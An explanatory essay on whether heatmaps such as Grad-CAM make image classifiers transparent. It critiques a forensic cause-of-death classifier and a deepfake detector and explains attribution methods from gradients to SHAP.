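# Whether heatmaps make an image classifier transparent: post-hoc explanation, interpretability and forensic use

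## What does it mean for a classifier to be transparent?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of several classes, normally by giving each class a score and choosing the highest. Classifiers sort holiday photographs, flag suspicious spots on medical scans and, in research, propose a cause of death from pictures of a body. Most of the accurate ones are neural networks. Developers train these on labelled examples instead of writing rules for them, so people usually cannot tell by inspecting a network why it chose a particular class. To address this, developers often add a heatmap, a coloured overlay that shows a score for each region's supposed importance to the decision. Grad-CAM is a widely used method for computing one. Many developers then call the classifier explainable or transparent.

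Those words could matter a lot in forensic medicine. *DRDarkNet* is a published model that sorts autopsy photographs by cause of death. Its developers collected 4,254 images in six classes: crush, choking, stabbing, gunshot, burns and drowning. A pathologist or court given an answer by such a model would want to know what it was based on.

### From pixels to scores

A computer stores a picture as a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255. *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course CS231n, shrinks the picture to four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and computes a score for each of three classes. The example is small enough that all the arithmetic fits in a small table. For each class, the classifier has four weights, one per pixel, and a constant called the bias. It multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias. In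 symbols, f(x, W) = Wx + b, where x is the list of pixels, W the table of weights and b the list of biases. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, so the second pixel contributes 1.3 × 231 = 300.3 to the dog score.

| Class | Pixel 1 (56) | Pixel 2 (231) | Pixel 3 (24) | Pixel 4 (2) | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.2 | −115.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 1.1 | −96.8 |
| Dog | 84.0 | 300.3 | 50.4 | 0 | 3.2 | 437.9 |
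| Ship | 0 | 57.75 | 4.8 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 60.75 |

(The lecture slide prints 61.95 for "ship", which leaves out the bias.) The answer is "dog".

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. In another of the lecture's examples, scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 first become 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and division then gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. For each training picture, the developer computes a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. If that probability was 0.13, the loss is 2.04; if it was 0.87, the loss is about 0.14. An optimisation procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. No person chooses any individual weight, and the procedure produces no explanation of why a weight has the value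 it does.

The four-pixel classifier's whole calculation is visible, so anyone can see that the second pixel supplies most of the dog score. The dog row of the table is in effect a perfect heatmap, because its contributions plus the bias equal the score.

This becomes impractical when the model is large. A colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels holds 1.44 million numbers, so even a linear classifier for the six causes of death would need 8.64 million weights. A deep network stacks many layers of this kind of arithmetic, with a simple non-linear function between them. Each of the three networks in *DRDarkNet* has tens of millions of parameters. Each step is still simple enough to check by hand, but a weight in a middle layer multiplies a number that earlier layers have computed from many pixels, and later layers transform the product again. The weight's effect on the final score therefore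 depends on the rest of the picture and on a great many other weights. Hardly any of the parameters mean anything on their own.

Researchers are getting better at working out what the parts of a network do. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi judged this an important update but thought the excitement around it was overdone. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay on the same result, still called the field "very far from being solved". The estimate is for a language model rather than an image classifier, and a list of what each neuron does would not explain how thousands of them combined to produce one score for one photograph.

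### Secrecy and complexity

People call a model a black box when they cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes two reasons for this. The function may be too complicated for any human to understand, its owner may keep it secret, or both.

Rudin's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts used to predict whether someone would be arrested again after release. Its formula left out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges had to weigh that themselves, and she suspects that many did not know it was missing, which the formula would have shown them.

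For a deep network, publishing the code and parameters helps much less. Anyone can download the three pre-trained networks that *DRDarkNet* builds on, including every weight, but nobody can tell from those weights why a photograph of a bruise is classified as "crush". Publishing is still worth doing because it ends the secrecy and lets outsiders run and test the model, but it doesn't make the model any less complex.

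A classifier's opacity also depends on who is examining it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes opacity to the developer, who may be unable to interpret the computation, to the domain expert, who may find no known science behind it, and to the lay user, who may find no common sense in it. An engineer could in principle trace a computation completely and still be unable to explain it to a pathologist in terms of known science.

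### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Much of the later vocabulary comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton divides ways of understanding a model into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from it. Transparency may apply to the whole model, its parts, or the procedure that trained it.

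A model is *simulatable* if a person given the input and the parameters can work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The four-pixel classifier is simulatable, but the linear classifier with 8.64 million weights is not, even though its mathematics is just as simple. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

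A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The large linear classifier does better here, since each weight belongs to one pixel and one class. But weights can be misleading. Lipton points out that the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Decomposability also requires meaningful inputs, which is a problem for *DRDarkNet* even before anyone draws a heatmap. Its classification stage uses a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, to produce 18 separate outputs, which a voting procedure then combines. Each output is based on 512 numbers that the networks computed and a selection procedure picked out. None of these numbers corresponds to a named concept in forensic medicine.

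*Algorithmic transparency* concerns how a model is trained. For a linear model, training provably converges to a unique solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep networks had no such guarantee, and that humans have none of these kinds of transparency either.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision, produced by a separate procedure after training. Lipton's examples include a sentence of text, a similar case from the training data, and a saliency map, which is another name for a heatmap. These explanations are attractive because they leave the model's parameters unchanged and so don't reduce its accuracy. For the same reason, they don't make the model any simpler.

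Developers build an interpretable model so that people can follow the computation that produces its answer. Rudin, who argues for using such models in high-stakes decisions, says no single definition of interpretability can fit every field. Developers often restrict the model's form, for instance to a handful of variables, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

The terms for these distinctions, such as "algorithmic transparency", are not used consistently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies that term to the way a model generates its output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which cites Lipton for its categories, applies it to models whose mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. A widely used survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), notes that the term has several readings,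 and *NEWRON* (2021) summarizes the survey's usage as covering both training and output. Read literally, the 2026 definition would count a deep network with published weights as algorithmically transparent, because every multiplication can be inspected, whereas Lipton would not.

"Interpretable" and "explainable" are used no more consistently. In the survey, interpretability is a passive feature of a model, while explainability is something the model or its developers actively do to make its workings clear. Rudin treats explaining a black box and building an interpretable model as competing approaches. Other authors use the two words interchangeably. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to review 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that only 11% formally defined what an explanation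 was supposed to achieve. The figure is approximate, because the researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand, and 88% of those matched their own. Even so, a developer who writes "our classifier is explainable" tells readers very little without specifying which sense is meant.

### Faithful, plausible, accurate

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is about language software, but its central distinction, between faithfulness and plausibility, applies equally to images. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reports what the model used. *Plausibility* is the degree to which the explanation looks right to a person. *Accuracy*, a property of the model rather than the explanation, is the share of cases the model answers correctly. Any of these can occur without the other two, as a hypothetical example of mortuary software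 shows.

An accurate classifier can have uninformative heatmaps. For example, it might name the correct cause of death in 97 of 100 new cases while a faulty plug-in scatters colour over each photograph at random. The overlay would look like noise and contain no information about the model.

A heatmap can be plausible even if it highlights something the classifier did not use. For example, a classifier might guess only from the overall brightness of the photograph, and usually be wrong, while a separate wound detector paints every wound red. Pathologists would find the overlay convincing because the colour is exactly where they would have looked themselves.

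The oddest combination is faithfulness alone. In this case, the classifier relies on the colour of the sheet under the body, which in this mortuary has no connection with the cause of death. The heatmap highlights only the sheet, so it shows exactly what the model used. But no pathologist would accept the sheet's colour as a reason, and the classifier's answers are no better than chance.

A viewer's approval of a heatmap is therefore evidence only of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also reject the argument that an explanation is faithful if users do better with it than without it. Suppose a program highlights random but meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users will learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights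 and will make better decisions, even though none of the highlights accurately show what the model used.

An explanation can reproduce a model's answers without showing how the model reached them. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a simple model to the outputs of the program COMPAS, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can match the outputs of a program that doesn't. Rudin shows that ProPublica's model could not settle whether COMPAS uses race, but not that COMPAS ignores it.

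Heatmaps also assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg describe without endorsing. It holds for the four-pixel classifier. In a deep network, the effect of one region can depend on what is in another, and then a single number per region leaves information out. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that any explanation simpler than the model will lose information, so they propose asking how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs, instead of requiring perfect faithfulness. That seems to be the only workable standard, but it still requires a test that the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same point about explanations for language models, arguing that a check that cannot refute an explanation cannot support it either. Yet of the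 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 23.5% said that they had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

### What a user may be asking

A person who asks for a transparent classifier may want to know what the model used. Only a faithful explanation provides that, and a heatmap provides at most part of it. Rudin reproduces two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Both mark a location without showing what the network did with it. The person may also want to know why the model output one class rather than another. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and notes that most conventional heatmap methods do not address the second question. A pathologist will often need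 to know why a classifier output "stabbing" and not "gunshot".

The same person may want to know whether the answer is right. Tests on cases with known answers address this directly, without an account of how the model works. Lipton observes that if trust just means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretability adds nothing. But the results depend on which test cases are chosen. In the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, he imagines a collection of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier that calls everything orange a basketball will score well on pictures from that collection, even those held back from training, but it will mislabel an actual orange.

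Or the person may want to contest the decision, as a defendant or a bereaved family might. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that explanation methods should make this easier through dialogue between the people affected and the developers, and that most methods of the time were at best reliable locally and misleading about the model as a whole. Lipton says a contestable decision requires reasoning based on propositions that someone could show to be false, and a way to change the decision if they are. "The model chose choking because of a ligature mark on the neck" is such a proposition, since a second pathologist can examine the neck and find no mark. A red patch over the neck is not that definite, so the family's lawyer has to guess what there is to dispute.

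## What is claimed when heatmaps are added to a forensic classifier?

*DRDarkNet*, by a group from Turkey and Australia, presents heatmaps of autopsy photographs and makes a claim about what they show. Forensic work needs "transparent and validated AI models", according to Delogu, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026) in *Deep learning and firearm wound classification*, because evidence can decide a verdict. *DRDarkNet* offers accuracy figures as evidence that its model works, and heatmaps as evidence that the model is transparent.

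### From photograph to cause of death

The photographs come from one centre's routine casework between 2015 and 2021. Of the 4,254 images, 1,808 show crush injuries, 977 stab wounds, 761 gunshot wounds, 327 choking, 254 burns and 127 drowning. (The abstract gives 765 for gunshot wounds, but only 761 fits the total.) The developers included a case only if a full autopsy had settled the cause of death, and they kept only photographs of the fatal injury, even when the body had others. People who already knew the cause of death therefore selected every photograph, and the model never had to tell a fatal wound from a non-fatal one on the same body.

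The program first shrinks each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, about a tenth of the pixels in an 800 by 600 picture. Three networks, DenseNet201, ResNet50 and DarkNet53, then process it. Each serves as a backbone, a network that turns an image into numbers for a later classifier. All three were pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly of everyday objects and animals, in 1,000 classes.

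The developers take numbers from two layers of each network, which gives six lists per photograph. One of these, the fully connected layer, normally holds the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so half of the lists describe a wound by how strongly it resembles things such as huskies and flutes. These numbers still carry useful information about shape and texture, and leaving them out lowered accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points.

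Three statistical procedures each pick the 512 numbers from each list that best separate the six causes of death. This gives 18 shorter lists, one for each support vector machine. The developers measure accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the photographs into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used as the test. The accuracy of the 18 machines ranged from 92.64% to 95.77%.

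In the last stage, a voting procedure discards outputs that lower the accuracy and takes the most common answer among several of the rest. This produces ten voted results, and the developers keep the most accurate of the 28 results, single or voted. In this case, the most accurate result came from a vote among nine machines.

| Backbones used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DarkNet53 | 93.54% |
| ResNet50 | 94.22% |
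| DenseNet201 | 95.77% |
| DenseNet201 and ResNet50 | 96.12% |
| All three | 96.47% |

### The claim and the argument behind it

To explain the model, the developers applied Grad-CAM to DarkNet53 and published example heatmaps for the six classes. They say the heatmaps highlight compressed tissue in crush cases, mainly the area around the neck in choking cases, wound margins in stabbings and shootings, and charred or discoloured skin in burns. For drowning, they say only that the highlighted areas are consistent with visible changes after death.

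They conclude that the model bases its predictions on "forensically meaningful injury characteristics" and that the analysis "reduces the black-box nature of the model". They add that such explanations support transparency, expert oversight and compliance with ethical and regulatory expectations.

The developers do not set out their reasoning step by step. Written out, it seems to be this:

1. The heatmap shows which parts of the photograph the model used.
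2. Those are the parts that a forensic expert would examine.
3. So the model reasons as an expert does.
4. So its answers are transparent and fit to support forensic work.

The first two statements are factual, and somebody could test them. The other two are inferences, and neither follows without further evidence.

### Which model do the heatmaps describe?

The first statement holds only if the heatmap describes the model that gives the answer and someone checks that it does so faithfully. *DRDarkNet*'s answer comes from the vote, but its heatmaps come from DarkNet53, the weakest of the three backbones on its own. Adding DarkNet53 to the other two raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, or about 15 photographs. The vote classified about 125 more photographs correctly than DarkNet53's best support vector machine did, so the two must have given different answers on at least that many.

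DarkNet53 may have contributed very little to the result. The developers do not list the nine machines that voted, but their procedure modifies an older one that ranks the outputs by accuracy and starts the vote with the best ones. *ASNET*, a model for diagnosing a spinal disease from MRI scans, uses the older procedure. If the nine most accurate machines voted here too, five of them used ResNet50, three used DenseNet201 and only one used DarkNet53. This breakdown is inferred from the published accuracies, and the pruning step could have changed which machines voted.

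More basically, the developers do not say how they attached a cause-of-death score to DarkNet53. Grad-CAM needs a score for a particular class because it uses that score's gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes inside the network. As trained on ImageNet, DarkNet53 has scores for huskies and flutes but none for stabbing or drowning.

The developers could have given DarkNet53 a new output layer with six classes and trained it on the autopsy photographs, in which case the heatmaps describe an additional classifier that takes no part in the majority vote. They could instead have traced the score of one support vector machine back through the network, which is mathematically possible and would describe one classifier that may take part in the vote. Or they could have used an ImageNet score, and the heatmap would then show what raised the network's score for some everyday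 object. They write that they use the networks "mainly as fixed feature extractors" and leave retraining to future work, which counts somewhat against the new output layer, though "mainly" leaves room for it. None of these options would produce a heatmap of the vote, which has no useful gradient because its result stays the same until enough classifiers switch and then jumps.

This matters because the developers also say that the explanation module indicates the regions "associated with the final decision". They report no test of faithfulness or other evidence to support that claim. They could have tested it without Grad-CAM's mathematics by covering the highlighted region, rerunning the whole pipeline and counting how often the voted answer changed, then doing the same with an equally large region elsewhere for comparison. The test would be imperfect, because a covered photograph is unlike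 anything in the training data, but it would at least examine the pipeline that produces the final decision.

A heatmap can contribute to classification in a pipeline like this one. *Automated Detection of Gastrointestinal Diseases*, which describes a similar model for endoscopy images, uses Grad-CAM to cut out a region and computes the classification features only from that region, so changing the heatmap changes the features. In *DRDarkNet*, deleting every heatmap would not change any of the answers.

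### Looking where an expert looks

Even if the heatmaps described the vote, researchers would need experts to outline the relevant areas before seeing any heatmap to show that the heatmaps mark what an expert would examine. The photographs should be a random sample that includes the model's mistakes. The developers provide only examples they call representative, without saying how they chose them, and their own description of where the colour falls.

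Evaluating the heatmaps would also require a baseline. Photographers usually point the camera at the wound, so an overlay that coloured the middle of every picture might also seem to pick out what an expert would.

Researchers often judge heatmaps by eye. *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (2024) describes a 2022 deepfake detector that combined several networks and used Grad-CAM. Its developers assessed the explanations on only a few images. In *AI‐Based Wound Measurement in a Telemedicine‐Style Workflow*, the researchers drew Grad-CAM maps for all their images, so the examples were not selected, but they still judged by eye whether the models had relied on "clinically plausible image regions".

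Some researchers do measure how well heatmaps match the manipulated parts of an image. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach* reports that its deepfake detector's heatmaps overlapped with the known manipulated parts of test images in 82% of cases. This is better evidence than a handful of pictures. The paper says the overlap enhances transparency, but overlap measures only whether the heatmap marks the right place.

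Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, are more careful about what such a comparison measures. They showed 52 AI-generated pictures to 100 people, who marked one or two points in each picture that looked artificial and wrote down why. The researchers turned the marks into a human heatmap and compared it with the output of 16 explanation methods applied to their own detectors. They call the result plausibility and distinguish it from faithfulness, which they did not test because they think the methods' original publications established it.

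On the same detector, Grad-CAM and seven related methods produced broadly similar maps, while SHAP and occlusion sensitivity produced very different ones. A developer's claim that the model "looks at" the right place therefore depends partly on the choice of method.

### The same place for a different reason

Even a perfect match in location would not show that the model reasons as an expert does. If a heatmap marks the neck in a choking case, the model may have responded to a ligature mark or simply to the neck itself. The *DRDarkNet* paper lists as a limitation that the body region and the background may have contributed to the accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the heatmaps show reliance on injury characteristics.

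Poletti and colleagues compared detector heatmaps with the specific reasons people gave. They sorted people's written reasons into 12 categories, such as faulty lighting, odd anatomy and illegible writing, and drew a separate human heatmap for each. For each category, they then found the highest average match that any method achieved on any detector, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same pattern). These scores ran from 0.18 for unnatural backgrounds to 0.43 for atypical behaviour by famous people, clearly lower than the scores for all the marks together. The researchers suggest that the detectors combine many low-level features and do not isolate the single concepts that people name. Part of the drop may occur because each category contains fewer marks and covers less of the picture. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a coloured area corresponds to a reason a person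 would give.

To show that a model distinguishes stab wounds from gunshot wounds as a pathologist does, researchers would have to vary the features a pathologist uses. They could compare photographs that differ in the wound's margin but not in body region, lighting or background, and check whether the model's answer changes as expected. *DRDarkNet* reports no such test.

Whatever the heatmaps look like, the model cannot reason as an expert does in one respect, because it gets only one small photograph of the outside of the body. Its developers write that forensic specialists determine the lethal mechanism by combining the internal examination with the full case information.

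### From expert-like reasoning to forensic use

The last step contains two conclusions. The first is that the answers are transparent. A faithful heatmap adds some information, so "reduces the black-box nature" could be true in a modest sense, but it would not let a pathologist follow the 18 lists of numbers or the vote. The second is that the model is fit to support forensic work. That needs evidence from new cases, because experts who reason in the approved way still make mistakes, and a model that reasoned exactly like them could too.

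The developers acknowledge that using images from a single centre limits how far the results generalise, because cameras, lighting and documentation routines differ between institutions. They plan to collect photographs from several centres, test the model on external data, handle injuries outside the six classes and estimate the model's uncertainty.

*DRDarkNet* is meant to support forensic specialists. Its developers rule out using it alone to determine a cause of death or giving it to non-specialists who lack the full medico-legal context. They think it may help with preliminary triage or teaching, under expert supervision, where forensic resources are scarce.

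But a misleading heatmap could also undermine expert supervision. The developers suggest that some stab wounds resemble gunshot wounds closely enough for the model to confuse them. A pathologist might receive the answer "gunshot" for a stab wound, with the wound's edge in red. The edge is the right place to highlight for either answer, so the heatmap doesn't reveal the mistake and may make the answer look better supported than it is. A specialist would lose little by ignoring the overlay and examining the wound.

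### A deepfake detector with the same promise

Others besides the group working on autopsy photographs make this claim. The German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB developed RealOrRender, a tool for recognising AI-generated images, with funding from the Federal Office for Information Security. It combines an ordinary deep-learning classifier with a second check, in which an image generator tries to reconstruct the picture. If the reconstruction is good, the picture is more likely to be AI-generated. Fraunhofer IOSB's *Reliably Detecting and Clearly Explaining Deepfake Images* gives an overall detection rate of between 85 and 91%.

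The tool explains its answers with heatmaps, which show how much each area of the picture contributed, and with segment-based explanations, which do the same for connected parts such as a face. Nadia Burkart, who heads the institute's explainable AI group, says that it can therefore be "clearly understood why an image is classified as real or AI-generated", and the institute describes such systems as "transparent and trustworthy". Police are among the intended users. Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Technologies for Identifying Deepfakes, Cyberattacks and Drone Threats* (2026) announced the tool for a police equipment fair in Leipzig and says the explanations will help users understand how the tool formed its assessment.

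The evidence here is better than for the autopsy classifier. In *Detection of Images Generated by Multi-Modal Models*, Burkart and colleagues (2025) evaluated several explanation methods with a range of metrics and found that some, including their own combination of existing methods, performed well and others did not. They also asked users to assess trust, helpfulness and persuasiveness. Those assessments are useful, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer is worse than no explanation, and a tool with this detection rate will regularly give wrong answers.

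A heatmap may also be unable to show the evidence the detector uses. Burkart mentions characteristic frequency patterns, meaning regularities in how brightness varies across a picture, as one possible sign of a synthetic image. A heatmap can colour the area where such a pattern occurs but cannot show the pattern itself, so a police officer who sees a red cheek may well look for something wrong with the cheek.

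Forensic scientists reached a similar verdict in *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025* (van Lierop, Najdenkoska and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 400 studies on generating and detecting deepfakes. They write that Grad-CAM and similar techniques give some insight into which areas influence a prediction but do not explain why those areas matter, and that visual explanations alone are usually not enough to understand the reasons behind a prediction. They are objecting to the step from "looks in the same place" to "reasons in the same way". Their view that heatmaps give some insight into which areas are influential lends support to the first statement of the argument, but nobody has shown that the *DRDarkNet* heatmaps mark areas which influenced the vote.

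The reviewers still call explainability vital in forensic practice, because experts have to rely on these methods for their conclusions in court. The reviewers also want researchers to give it more priority. They see little problem where a simple classifier uses features that people already understand. For deep networks, they also see shortcomings in the alternatives to Grad-CAM. Methods that alter parts of the picture and measure how the score changes can introduce new artefacts, which is a problem when the detector looks for artefacts. Showing the user similar example images leaves the decision criteria opaque.

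van Lierop and colleagues also warn that an explanation can bias its user by drawing attention to some parts of the input and away from others. For a pathologist, that could mean studying the red wound margin closely and passing over a faint mark elsewhere on the skin.

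## How is a heatmap computed, and what does it measure?

Heatmaps can be computed in very different ways. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*, sort the post-hoc methods into three families. One passes information backwards from the classifier's score to the pixels, one weights the network's internal maps, and one alters the picture and records how the score changes. A further set of methods, for a newer kind of network called the transformer, is based on the network's attention weights.

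### Gradients

A gradient is the slope of the score as one number changes and all the others stay the same. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for every pixel. Near a particular photograph, they replace the network with a linear approximation:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here S is the score for one class, I is the list of pixel values and w is the list of slopes. Each pixel has three slopes, one per colour channel, and the heatmap shows the largest of the three, ignoring sign. A single backward pass through the network computes all the slopes, so the method is fast. The heatmap shows the pixels where a small change would affect the score most.

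Those may not be the pixels that produced the score. In the four-pixel classifier from the Stanford lecture, the slopes of the dog score are the weights 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0. A gradient map would mark the third pixel most strongly, although it contributed only 50.4 points and the second pixel contributed 300.3. Multiplying each slope by its pixel value gives each pixel's contribution, but only because that classifier is linear.

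In a deep network, the gradient can be zero even where the evidence was decisive, which researchers call saturation. For example, if the score is f(x) = min(x, 1), where x is the amount of evidence, it rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, both the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input are 0, even though the score would have been 0 without the evidence.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to motivate a method called integrated gradients. The developer first picks a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of evidence, usually an all-black image. The program then moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the photograph x and collects the gradients along the way:

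IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Between the baseline of 0 and the input of 2, min(x, 1) has a slope of 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the rise in the score. In general, the values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. Programs approximate the integral, typically with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

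Integrated gradients therefore measure each pixel's share of that difference, and the shares depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, the first factor in the formula is zero for any black pixel, so that pixel's share is always zero. This could matter for autopsy photographs, because badly charred skin is nearly black. The heatmap could leave the skin almost uncoloured even if the classifier had used it to recognise the burn.

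Sundararajan and his co-authors also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and it proves four new versions with different sets of conditions. The theorems are useful for choosing between methods, but not for choosing a baseline.

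### Grad-CAM and its correction

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that gradient maps of individual pixels tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM avoids this by using feature maps. In a convolutional network, a feature map is a small grid of numbers called activations. Each activation measures how strongly a learned pattern occurs in one part of the image. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) recommend the maps from the last convolutional layer, which represent the most abstract patterns but still preserve position.

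The calculation starts with the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of every feature map Aᵏ. The program averages the gradients within each map, which gives one weight per map. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative results to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Z is the number of cells in a map, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

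The averaging can put the colour in the wrong place. Suppose a network has a single 2 by 2 feature map, and the score is a linear function of its four cells with no bias.

| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Contribution to the score | Grad-CAM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Top right | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean gradient is (0 + 3 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 1, so Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by 1. The top-left cell gets the strongest colour, although it contributes nothing to the score. The top-right cell contributes all 6 points, but its colour is only half as strong.

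Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, correct this by leaving out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, cell by cell, and then adds up the maps:

H = Σₖ (∂y/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ

The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example, H is the contribution column of the table. Draelos and Carin prove that in any network where a single linear layer follows the last convolutional layer, the cells of H plus the bias add up to the score. The gradients in such a network are the weights of the linear layer, so the sum works as it does in the dog row of the four-pixel classifier.

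In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau also attribute the problem to Grad-CAM applying one weight to a whole map, even if later layers use parts of the map differently or ignore some of them.

The guarantee for HiResCAM applies only to cells of the feature map, and a cell in the last layer may depend on a much larger part of the photograph than the square it covers in the heatmap. The guarantee also doesn't extend to networks with several fully connected layers at the end, for which Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method with such a guarantee.

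The correction makes no difference for many common networks. ResNets and DenseNets end in global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean, followed by one linear layer. An extra unit of activation therefore has the same effect anywhere in a map, so all the gradients within that map are equal and averaging them doesn't change them.

In the 2 by 2 example, the mean activation is 1.5, so a pooled network with a weight of 4 would also give a score of 6. Its gradient would be 1 in every cell, so the top-left cell would contribute 4 points and the top-right cell 2. Grad-CAM draws the same heatmap for both networks, but the heatmap shows the cells' actual contributions only for the pooled one.

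DarkNet53, the network behind the heatmaps in *DRDarkNet*, also has a global average pooling layer. If the developers applied Grad-CAM to the feature maps just before that layer, averaging the gradients lost no information. This holds for any class score, so it doesn't show which one they used.

### Altering the picture

One can also measure a region's importance by covering it. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes how to do this with a grey square that slides across the picture. At each position, the program runs the classifier again and records the probability of the correct class:

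drop(r) = p(x) − p(x with region r covered)

In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and the most probable class became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the network's most active feature map responded to text on the car, but the answer was most sensitive to the wheel. As in the 2 by 2 example, a strong activation did not mean a strong influence on the answer.

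Occlusion measures how a classifier's output changes when one region of the image is covered and the rest is left unchanged. It needs no gradients or feature maps, so it works on any classifier, including one whose final step is a vote.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, covers many regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the picture into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar-looking pixels. They create random versions of the picture with some of the patches greyed out and run the classifier on each. Then they fit a simple linear model g to the results by minimising

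Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z lists which patches are visible, f(z) is the classifier's output for that version of the image, and π(z) makes versions that resemble the original count more. A penalty limits how many patches may have a non-zero weight in g. A patch's weight estimates how much the output rises, on average, when the patch is visible in images similar to this one.

A heatmap based on which patches of an image are present or absent cannot explain some classifier behaviour. Ribeiro and his co-authors give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". A cause-of-death classifier that responded to the overall tint of one camera's photographs could not be explained this way either.

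A LIME explanation is also only as good as its linear model's fit to the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating this fit and showing the user the result, which a coloured overlay alone does not include.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The regions of the picture are the team. Imagine adding them one at a time and noting how much each one raises the score when it arrives. The result depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

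φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

M is the number of regions, and the sum runs over every set S of regions without region i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i, and the second is how much i then adds.

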